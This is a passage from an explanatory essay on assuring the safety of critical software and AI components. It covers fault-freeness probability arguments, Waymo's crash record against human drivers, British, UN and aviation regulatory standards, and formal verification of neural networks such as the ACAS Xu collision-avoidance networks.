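The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.99, the program has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing dangerously, however many flights the fleet makes, which is a claim that no amount of testing can support by itself.

Experience in use then improves the estimate. Let x be the chance that a faulty program survives t hours. The chance of surviving 2t hours is p + (1 − p)x², and the chance of surviving the first t is p + (1 − p)x. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a program which has already run for t hours without failure will run for another t. With p = 0.9 this is

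(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

Nobody knows x, because nobody knows how bad a faulty version would be. For t = 1,000 hours, some possible failure rates give these results:

| Failure rate if the program is faulty | Chance of another 1,000 hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 500 hours | 98.7% |
| 1 in 1,390 hours | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99.9% |

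A program that failed every hundred hours would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails every 100,000 hours will probably survive the next thousand. The worst failure rate lies in between, where x, a faulty program's chance of surviving a thousand hours, is about 0.487. Even at that rate, the overall chance of surviving the next thousand hours is about 97.4 percent. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no mixture of rates can give a lower figure. Anyone who accepts that p, the probability that the program has no faults, is 0.9 can therefore use 97.4 percent as a lower bound without knowing how often a faulty version would fail.

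Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started from ignorance, had only an even chance of seeing the software run without failure for another period as long as its clean record, and a 9 percent chance over a period ten times as long. If the observer instead starts with a probability of p = 0.9 that the software will never fail, the chance over the longer period is at least 92.7 percent, and it cannot fall below 90 percent over any period.

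This still leaves a large gap before certification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that flight tests might provide a thousand flights, while a successful aircraft type may eventually make between 100 million and a billion. They suggest that the authorities need confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service. If nothing goes wrong, those flights provide the evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. If the fleet doubles its flying every period, it will make about as many flights in the next period as it has made in total so far, as in the worked example. Regulators seem to work this way, though it means that early passengers take part in the test.

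A single dangerous failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the program has a fault. The probability p that the program is faultless falls to zero, and the earlier hours of failure-free operation lose most of their value as evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength because it matches how people respond when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to take it out of service and look for the cause.

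By the same reasoning, a regulator could require fewer tests if reviews gave enough confidence in the software. Rushby explains that nuclear regulators assume the software is faulty and typically ask for tests to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted the reviews as showing that p was at least 0.9, tests showing less than one failure in 100 demands would give the same overall figure. By the 3/r rule, the software would then have to handle about 300 demands without a failure instead of 3,000.

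### Where p comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to estimate p. First, an organisation could count earlier, similar products of the same process that turned out to have no faults. Eight such products in a row justify p = 0.9 for the ninth, and 98 justify 0.99, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods. Second, the organisation could estimate how many faults a program contains before the final checks and what share those checks catch. If it expects two dangerous faults and the checks catch 95 percent of them, an average of 0.1 remain, and the chance that none remain is about 90 percent.

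Both estimates depend on knowing that past products had no faults, but anyone can know only that none were found. Strigini and Povyakalo reasonably reply that a long record without observed failures shows that a product's failure rate was zero or very close to it, and that over a limited period a rate that low is nearly as good as zero.

Getting the data is harder. Daniels doubts that industry would release historical figures on DO-178B software, or even that such figures exist. Expert opinion is a weak substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that the people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, learn every day whether they were right, while certifiers of critical software almost never do. In 2014, Rushby and colleagues were still planning to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given objective would ever fail because of the kind of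 fault it targets. They would then compare the answers with the performance of systems in service.

Program size is another difficulty. If dangerous faults occurred at random, at one per 100,000 lines, a program of 10,000 lines would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none, and a program of a million lines would have about one chance in 20,000. Strigini and Povyakalo expect fault-free results mainly from products that are inherently simple. Even simple products need a higher p when a system depends on several of them. If an aircraft has ten critical programs with p = 0.9 each, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten are free of dangerous faults is only 35 percent. At p = 0.99 it is 90 percent.

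Critics can also question what "fault-free" covers. This argument bears on safety only if a program that correctly implements a dangerous requirement counts as faulty. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors, so p has to account for errors in requirements, the part of the work where aviation does worst.

A proof can also raise p, so the argument does not favour testing over proof, but it can be used to judge how much a proof is worth. If reviews and tests already justify p = 0.99, a proof can remove at most the last one percent of doubt. That could still be worth a great deal for flight controls, and much less for software whose failures people can easily survive.

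### Spending the money elsewhere

Hoare expects that engineers will always reach a point where a sufficiently precise specification costs more to write than it is worth, and where testing is adequate and cheaper. By this argument, a company or regulator with a fixed safety budget should spend it where it prevents the most harm, which may not be on proving code.

The aviation accident record suggests that money would do more good if spent on requirements than on code, and Daniels has called for engineers to get better at writing and checking requirements. He thinks formal methods can help with this too, so his advice counts only against proving code first. New software can also save lives. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, have largely ended a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths,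 and Rushby notes that only software made these systems possible. If a proof requirement had delayed them by a few years, the delay would probably have led to more deaths than the proofs could have prevented.

But a company that saves money by skipping proof can cut its prices or keep the profit instead of spending the savings on safety. Hoare cites a US Department of Commerce report that put the cost of programming errors at tens of billions of dollars a year, most of which users paid rather than producers. A producer that weighs only its own costs will therefore stop checking too early. The argument from proportion gives a regulator good reason to compare ways of saving lives, but it gives little support for leaving the choice to the supplier.

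### What the record leaves out

Hoare drew on the experience of programmers and managers in industry, and gave special thanks to leading practitioners at firms such as IBM and Digital. These people worked on systems that had survived. Hoare acknowledges that owners cancel many projects before delivery, and those projects are never counted as failures in service. This survivorship bias matters less for airliners, because investigators study every crash whether or not the product was a success.

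Under-reporting is a more serious problem outside aviation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, write that fear of liability or lost business makes it difficult to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. They call the accidents with that radiation therapy machine the most serious computer-related accidents to date, but only among those that were non-military and admitted. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, says that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. A hospital or factory can overlook a software fault much more easily than an airline can overlook a crash. MacKenzie's low count of deaths is therefore weaker evidence than aviation's record. According to yabrielus, one of MacKenzie's own conclusions was that systematic data are needed.

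Another of MacKenzie's concluding headings is "self-negating prophecies", presumably meaning warnings that make people careful enough to prevent what they predict. If fear of software kept engineers from giving it dangerous tasks until they had simple designs and backups, then the pessimists' warnings are partly responsible for software's good record, and it would be a mistake to cite that record as a reason to stop worrying.

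The strongest objection is that the record may not apply to new systems. Rushby describes an industry in which aircraft designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so slow, consensus-based guidance can keep up. But flight software has been doubling in size every two years, a 32-fold increase per decade. If the number of faults per line stays the same, failures should grow with the code. Functions that once had separate computers now share them, and manufacturers have moved much of the programming to suppliers without the same tradition of safety. Pilots have also rescued some flights after the automation failed. Attackers can look for rare faults that ordinary use would never reach.

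Many companies now want to deploy software that is large, changes every week and must not fail. Neither telephone exchanges nor airliners provide a track record for such software. Exchange software was huge and changed constantly, but a dropped call was acceptable. A comparable failure in an airliner's critical software was not, though that software was smaller and changed slowly.

The US National Research Council's 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems* asked developers to state explicitly which properties they claim for a system and to give evidence for them, but it left the choice of method open. It also held that testing alone is usually not enough, so the evidence must normally include some analysis of the software itself. A developer could meet this standard without a formal proof, but not by pointing to the good record of other people's software.

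## Replacing a person with an AI component

An AI component that takes over driving or flying replaces a person, so it makes sense to compare it with that person as well as with other software. Drivers, pilots and doctors pass examinations, get licences and work under some supervision, without anyone proving that they will always act correctly. The authorities can take away their licences if they do badly enough. Under the human standard, a machine would be judged in much the same way and accepted if it does the task at least as safely as a competent person.

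If a machine is already somewhat safer than the people doing the job, waiting for a proof before deploying it will lead to more deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying a slightly safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. But the model assumes that the machine is safer, which a regulator still has to find out.

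### Licensing a machine by examination

Regulators could examine machines much as they examine people. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, proposed this in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019). The University of Michigan's *Driver’s licenses for self-driving cars?* describes a similar proposal by Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who argue, among other things, that cars will differ in how well they drive because manufacturers will use different sensors, maps and software. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, reports that Henry Liu, also at Michigan, wants the US government to develop a national test.

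*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) turns the idea into a procedure. A regulator lists the qualities that the human licensing process assesses, then works out how to assess each one in software. The paper warns that the same quality may need a different assessment in a machine. British examiners, for example, ask learner drivers to read a number plate from 20 metres. A person who can do that can almost certainly see a cyclist too, but a camera and neural network that can read the plate might still miss the cyclist.

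### The human standard in British and UN rules

Britain has put the human standard into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to achieve safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall.

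The Department for Transport published the draft principles in *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026). It chose "equivalent to" over "higher than", partly because nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent. It stresses that the standard is already above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. When an earlier government proposed the same level, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted machines held to a higher standard.

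The department also considered but left out a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results for some years, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also become available only after the vehicle is on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise it. So the draft concentrates on how a vehicle behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. Two government agencies have already applied an adapted version of the driving examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter reference point, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

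The United Nations forum for vehicle rules took a similar approach in June 2026, when it approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, and monitor and report performance after deployment. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on these processes and on a safety case more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a companion regulation, likewise finds no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

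UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the regulation under which countries approve vehicles cannot take effect before late January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers can still partly decide what "competent and careful" means. In May 2026 Britain proposed explanatory text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which a manufacturer would explain how it had applied the phrase. It could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or with a list of good driving behaviours, so two companies could meet the same standard while interpreting it differently. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but describes them as a beginning and not as "definitive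 validation" of the technology.

Neither Britain nor the UN asks for a formal proof, or for a statistical demonstration that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

### How many miles it takes to match people

Such a demonstration is possible for driving, although it takes a lot of miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The 3/r rule from the testing argument applies to miles as well as hours, so to be 95 percent confident that a fleet is no worse than this, the fleet must drive

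ln 20 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it again.

Proving a modest improvement is much harder. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 44. Counts of that size vary by six or seven in either direction by chance, so the fleet would need roughly 5 billion miles for its expected result to count as a significant improvement. Even then, more deaths than expected would leave the improvement unproven.

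These are large numbers, but a big fleet can reach them. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the American death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, while aviation's target is one failure per billion hours. Human drivers have fatal crashes often enough for a regulator to measure whether a machine is safer. Comparing a machine with airline pilots would be far harder, because airliners crash so rarely.

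Testing for less severe outcomes takes fewer miles. In the cities where Waymo operates, human-driven cars are in crashes with serious or fatal injuries about 0.21 times per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo uses police records to compare their crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and it counts every crash regardless of fault.

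| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the assumptions that crashes happen independently and that the human rate is known exactly. The second assumption makes little difference when human drivers cover billions of miles.

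This is strong evidence that the cars do better than the average driver for these outcomes on these streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own staff (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), used the same general method and found 85 percent fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles. The estimate has improved as the cars have driven more miles. The company takes its crash data from reports that US law requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

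Critics object that the comparison for injuries of any severity raises the human rate by assuming that people fail to report 32 percent of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo admits that this national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. The other two rows have no correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

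The choice of human driver matters more. Waymo uses the average driver as its benchmark, whereas the standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If careful drivers had only a fifth as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had about 12 over the distance Waymo drove, still above the upper limit of about nine that is statistically consistent with Waymo's three. For injuries of any severity, the same assumption gives about 205 crashes against Waymo's 183, a difference too small to show which is safer. A comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses the need for a stricter benchmark. Compared with recent car models only, Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer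 for injuries.

Koopman (2023), an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Congress that American driving had been getting worse in the preceding years and that people can do better without automation. If a country improved its roads and enforced its speed limits, the standard set by human drivers would rise, and some machines that meet it today would fail.

The record also covers only some kinds of driving. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The figures leave out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow, so the 95 percent figure cannot be applied to a country road in winter.

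The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their test requires a record without deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Few people would blame the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault includes the crash. The national death rate also covers freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Serious crashes are a reasonable but imperfect guide to fatal ones.

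### Copies that fail together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before going ahead. The cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came late.

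Human drivers were confused too, but not all in the same way. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) observes that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against fleet-wide failure. Suppose a thousand human drivers meet a rare situation that 1 percent of drivers cannot handle. About ten get stuck, and the rest drive round them. If a thousand copies of one program meet a situation that the program has a 1 percent chance of being unable to handle, there is a 99 percent chance that none get stuck and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately, and copies of a program share all their mistakes.

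An average crash rate is therefore a poor measure of this kind of risk. The San Francisco stoppage has almost no effect on a table of injuries, though it could have delayed an ambulance. The confidence intervals in the table also depend on crashes being independent. If some condition would make hundreds of cars crash on the same day but has not yet occurred, neither the count of three serious crashes nor the interval around it reflects that risk.

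*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also mentions an advantage of identical copies. Testing every human operator in depth would be impractical, but engineers can test one copy at great length and apply the result to the whole fleet. When they fix a fault, they can fix it in every car. Whether a fleet of copies is safer than a varied population of drivers depends on how much its engineers test for rare conditions that affect many cars at once. Comparing the cars with individual drivers gives engineers no particular reason to run those tests.

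### What a passed test implies

A short driving test is enough for a person because the examiner can assume that the candidate wants to stay safe and has spent years learning how children, dogs and falling ladders behave. The test only has to check the skills specific to driving. The World Economic Forum (2018) argues that a test for self-driving cars should be more rigorous because an examiner cannot rely on a machine to have instinct, reflexes or a sense of self-preservation.

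This is a serious problem for licensing by examination, including under the British draft. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That inference is fairly good for people, because the same understanding produces their behaviour in the test and in unfamiliar situations. But a network may behave well in the test for reasons that fail elsewhere. Manufacturers can also train a vehicle on the kinds of situation they expect an examiner to use, far more thoroughly than any learner could practise them.

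A different sort of examination can reduce the difficulty. Testers can run a machine through a hundred thousand simulated emergencies, including ones in which no examiner would put a person, and repeat the whole examination after every change. This is less like a driving test than ordinary software testing, and it depends just as much on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the testers thought of the right situations.

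### New software and the old record

A person who has driven for 20 years without a crash will be more or less the same driver next month, while a self-driving fleet may be running new software by then. For testing purposes, even a small repair makes a new program, and changes in a retrained network can be harder to trace than an edited line of code.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It reasonably explains that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part for firm conclusions. The pooled figure does show how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. To assess a new release, the company relies on internal checks of each candidate version and a safety case.

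A new software version can build its own safety record much faster for serious crashes than for deaths. Waymo passed 220 million miles in March 2026 and 271 million in June, or about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version could cover the 14 million miles needed for serious crashes in about a month, and a version as good as its predecessors would have roughly an 85 percent chance of completing them without one. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about 16 months, by which time the company would probably have replaced the software several times. The earlier versions' record then helps only if there is reason to think that each update is at least as safe as the last, and that reason has to come from how the company develops and checks its software, as it does in aviation.

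In either case the new version gets its record by driving among the public.

### The person as a safeguard

Society has accepted unproved software in aircraft with a human pilot present, so the argument from present practice does not by itself justify replacing the pilot with an unproved AI component.

Airline pilots often deal with faulty equipment. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a working group of American regulators and industry, used records from observers who sat in the cockpit during normal flights. Pilots had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of those flights. Most of the malfunctions were presumably minor, many had nothing to do with software, and an automatic system could handle some of them, so the figure doesn't show how many flights would crash without a pilot. But it does show that the safety record of airliners belongs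 to the aircraft and crew together, and that accident reports miss much of what the crew contributes because they don't cover flights that land safely.

The same bias affects a popular statistic about cars. The Department for Transport cites a finding that human error contributed to 88 percent of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. This is a good reason to look for better drivers, but it doesn't show that machines would prevent 88 percent of collisions, because machines will make errors of their own and nobody records the collisions that people avoid.

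People are also an imperfect safeguard. The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes could not overcome the software. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never fails, because the work is dull.

Companies that remove the driver often keep staff who can help the car remotely. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Sharing a few remote staff among many cars is efficient on a normal day, but it makes those staff a common point of failure. If 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every ten hours, two people can nearly always keep up. If a power cut means each car needs that help every ten minutes, the work rises sixtyfold and the company needs 100 people at once, whereas a fleet with a driver in every car would already have 1,000.

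### How aviation regulators treat learned components

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, rejects the analogy with a licensed person. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it states the principle as "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human," and holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The FAA has two main reasons. First, people who think of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, when its malfunctions are notably different. Second, a machine cannot be responsible for anything, so when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the designer.

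The FAA still does not demand proof. It expects its existing regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable, to be adequate for components that stop learning before they enter service. Each new version must go through safety assurance again. Components that keep learning in flight remain a research topic, because nobody can check every version of a component that keeps changing.

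The FAA accepts that engineers cannot trace requirements down into a neural network, because its thousands of weights do not correspond to particular requirements. Detailed guidance such as DO-178C is therefore inadequate for learned components. The roadmap proposes heavy stress testing and new methods of assurance, perhaps including criteria for choosing suitable formal methods. It also recommends that companies first gain experience on small drones and less critical functions.

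EASA, the European regulator, has gone further towards actual rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications cover assurance of the learning process, including the data and the trained model. They deal with AI that assists people or works alongside them, but offer no route to approval for a system that replaces the crew. This fits the timetable in EASA's earlier roadmap, which *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) summarises as pilot assistance and teamwork between people and AI this decade, and fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

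So both regulators ask for more than the human standard, but they do not require proof. They are also starting with uses in which a person can still notice when the component is wrong.

### Comparing the system with and without the person

What a regulator needs to know is whether the whole system gets safer when the person leaves it. Suppose that equipment malfunctions dangerously on a fraction f of flights, the crew deals successfully with a share c of these malfunctions, and the crew's own errors cause accidents on a fraction h. Suppose too that the automation that replaces the crew brings no new dangers. Then the accident rate is

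with the crew: f(1 − c) + h

without the crew: f

Removing the crew makes flying safer only if the crew causes more accidents than it prevents (fc < h).

An invented example shows how much it can matter to count the accidents pilots prevent as well as those they cause. Suppose equipment malfunctions dangerously once in 10,000 flights, pilots safely handle 999 of every 1,000 malfunctions, and their own mistakes cause two accidents in 10 million flights. Those 10 million flights would have 1,000 malfunctions but only three accidents, one from a malfunction and two from pilot error. Without pilots, there would be 1,000 accidents. An investigator who looked only at the three accidents would still conclude that pilots are the main problem.

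To break even, the equipment would have to have no more than three dangerous malfunctions in 10 million flights, which is over 300 times better than before. The amount of evidence must increase by the same factor. By the 3/r rule, 30,000 trouble-free flights could support the original claim of one malfunction in 10,000 flights, but supporting the new claim would take about 10 million. Even if the code is identical, it needs this stronger evidence because it has lost the safeguard that made weaker evidence good enough.

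Driving is different because h is so large. People crash often enough that a machine can be far from perfect and still be safer, and a fleet's operator can measure the difference in service. On the evidence so far, a city could reasonably let Waymo's cars replace human drivers on the kinds of street where they already operate, without any formal proof about their software. The city should still ask how the fleet would cope with an earthquake or a network outage, because crash statistics will not show that.

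When testing cannot provide the necessary evidence, a regulator can require proof, keep the person, restrict the conditions of use, or require a guard, a simple component that overrides the complex one when a stated safety limit is about to be broken. The choice depends largely on whether the system can safely stop operating. A car whose software cannot select an action can usually stop, although a few hundred stopped cars are a hazard. An airliner has to keep flying until it lands, so there is a much stronger case for requiring that whatever replaces the pilot be formally verified, or at least kept within limits by a verified component.

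## Proving a neural network, or proving a guard around it

A trained neural network is easy to describe mathematically. Its weights are fixed numbers, and it computes its output from its input by repeating multiplication, addition and one simple non-linear step many times. A tool can therefore prove things about it in principle, as it can about any other program. But the computation a proof needs grows very quickly with the size of the network, and for many tasks nobody can say precisely what the tool should prove.

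### Checking the advice of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It measures the position and speed of another aircraft and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so no number of simulations can cover them all.

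In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of these networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and it gives the advice with the lowest score. Six layers, with 300 units in total, connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of the previous layer's values and passes on max(0, x), a function called a ReLU.

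One of the ten properties says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in this range for which that score is the lowest. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

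Everything in this search is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU has two linear cases. It outputs its input x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. Once the solver has assumed one case for every unit, the whole network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can quickly determine whether a counterexample exists.

For example, a network might have two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, the solver checks two cases. If x is at least 0, the output is x, and if x is at most 0, the output is −x. Neither can exceed 1 in this range, so the property holds.

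Each extra unit doubles the number of possible combinations, so 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting in practice. It calculates bounds on the number entering each unit, which often show whether the unit is on or off. If x in the small example lies between 0.5 and 1, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so neither needs splitting. For the other units, Reluplex starts from a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule, repairs it, and splits a unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

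| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
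| Four properties that each fix the advice for one situation | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The refutation in the last row exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless and resulted from a fault in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

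The ten properties concern only the advice, so proving them does not prove that the aircraft will not collide. Whether following the advice keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

### What the tools could do in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, which allows less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem. Some of these problems took days in the original experiments. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The leading tools still split units into cases, but they rely much more on using graphics processors to calculate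 bounds quickly.

A score of 94 percent overstates the field's progress, because people choose competition problems partly for being feasible. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems used it, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The image-classification problems included two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. These had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in large language models, and they classified about 60 percent of their test images correctly. For the problem based on YOLO, a popular object detector, the proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one that takes images 52 pixels square.

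Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then becomes less accurate. One set of problems uses two of the best networks of this kind, which sort small photographs into ten classes. The better one classifies only 57 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, while ordinary networks manage more than 95 percent. If every colour value in a photograph may change by up to 8 steps out of 255, its answer is provably stable and correct for about 35 percent of the test photographs. A car maker that accepted a similar loss of accuracy would have a pedestrian detector with provable answers that misses far more pedestrians.

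The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, which two researchers produced in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding assistant. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if a tool wrongly claims to have proved a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, they don't record the error. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, trusting most results means trusting a large and complicated verifier.

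### Exact numbers and real hardware

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. With 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the next larger value the format can hold is 100,000,008. A computer evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore gets 0 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can differ between machines or software versions, so the same network can give slightly different results on two machines.

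The bug in binary search came from the same kind of gap. Here the differences are usually tiny, but they matter for inputs close to the border between two answers, which are the inputs a verifier has to rule out.

In 2026 the organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules because of this. They had been accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. Now a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers check the output by running the network on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline results are now reproducible but still depend on that implementation.

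The verifier's own arithmetic has the same weakness. Reluplex used floating point because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error and recalculated when the error became too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. At least one current tool, PyRAT, is designed to allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A regulator that accepted a proof about a network would have to ask which arithmetic and hardware the proof covers.

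### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to write because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The input to a car's vision system is a grid of colour values. To prove that it recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define, in terms of those values, exactly which grids show a pedestrian. People can't do that, which is why engineers train a network on examples instead of writing the rules. If they had such a definition, they could run it in the car and would have much less need for the network.

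Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph x that the network classifies correctly and show that every image x′ within a small distance δ gets the same label:

if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then label(x′) = label(x)

The notation on the left means that no single value changes by more than δ. This property is useful, especially against someone who makes invisible changes to an image to fool the network. But it covers only images very close to the photographs that researchers happened to choose. If a pedestrian in one of those photographs takes one more step, the new image is far outside the range covered.

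A more realistic test moves the camera instead of changing each pixel independently. In one such VNN-COMP benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

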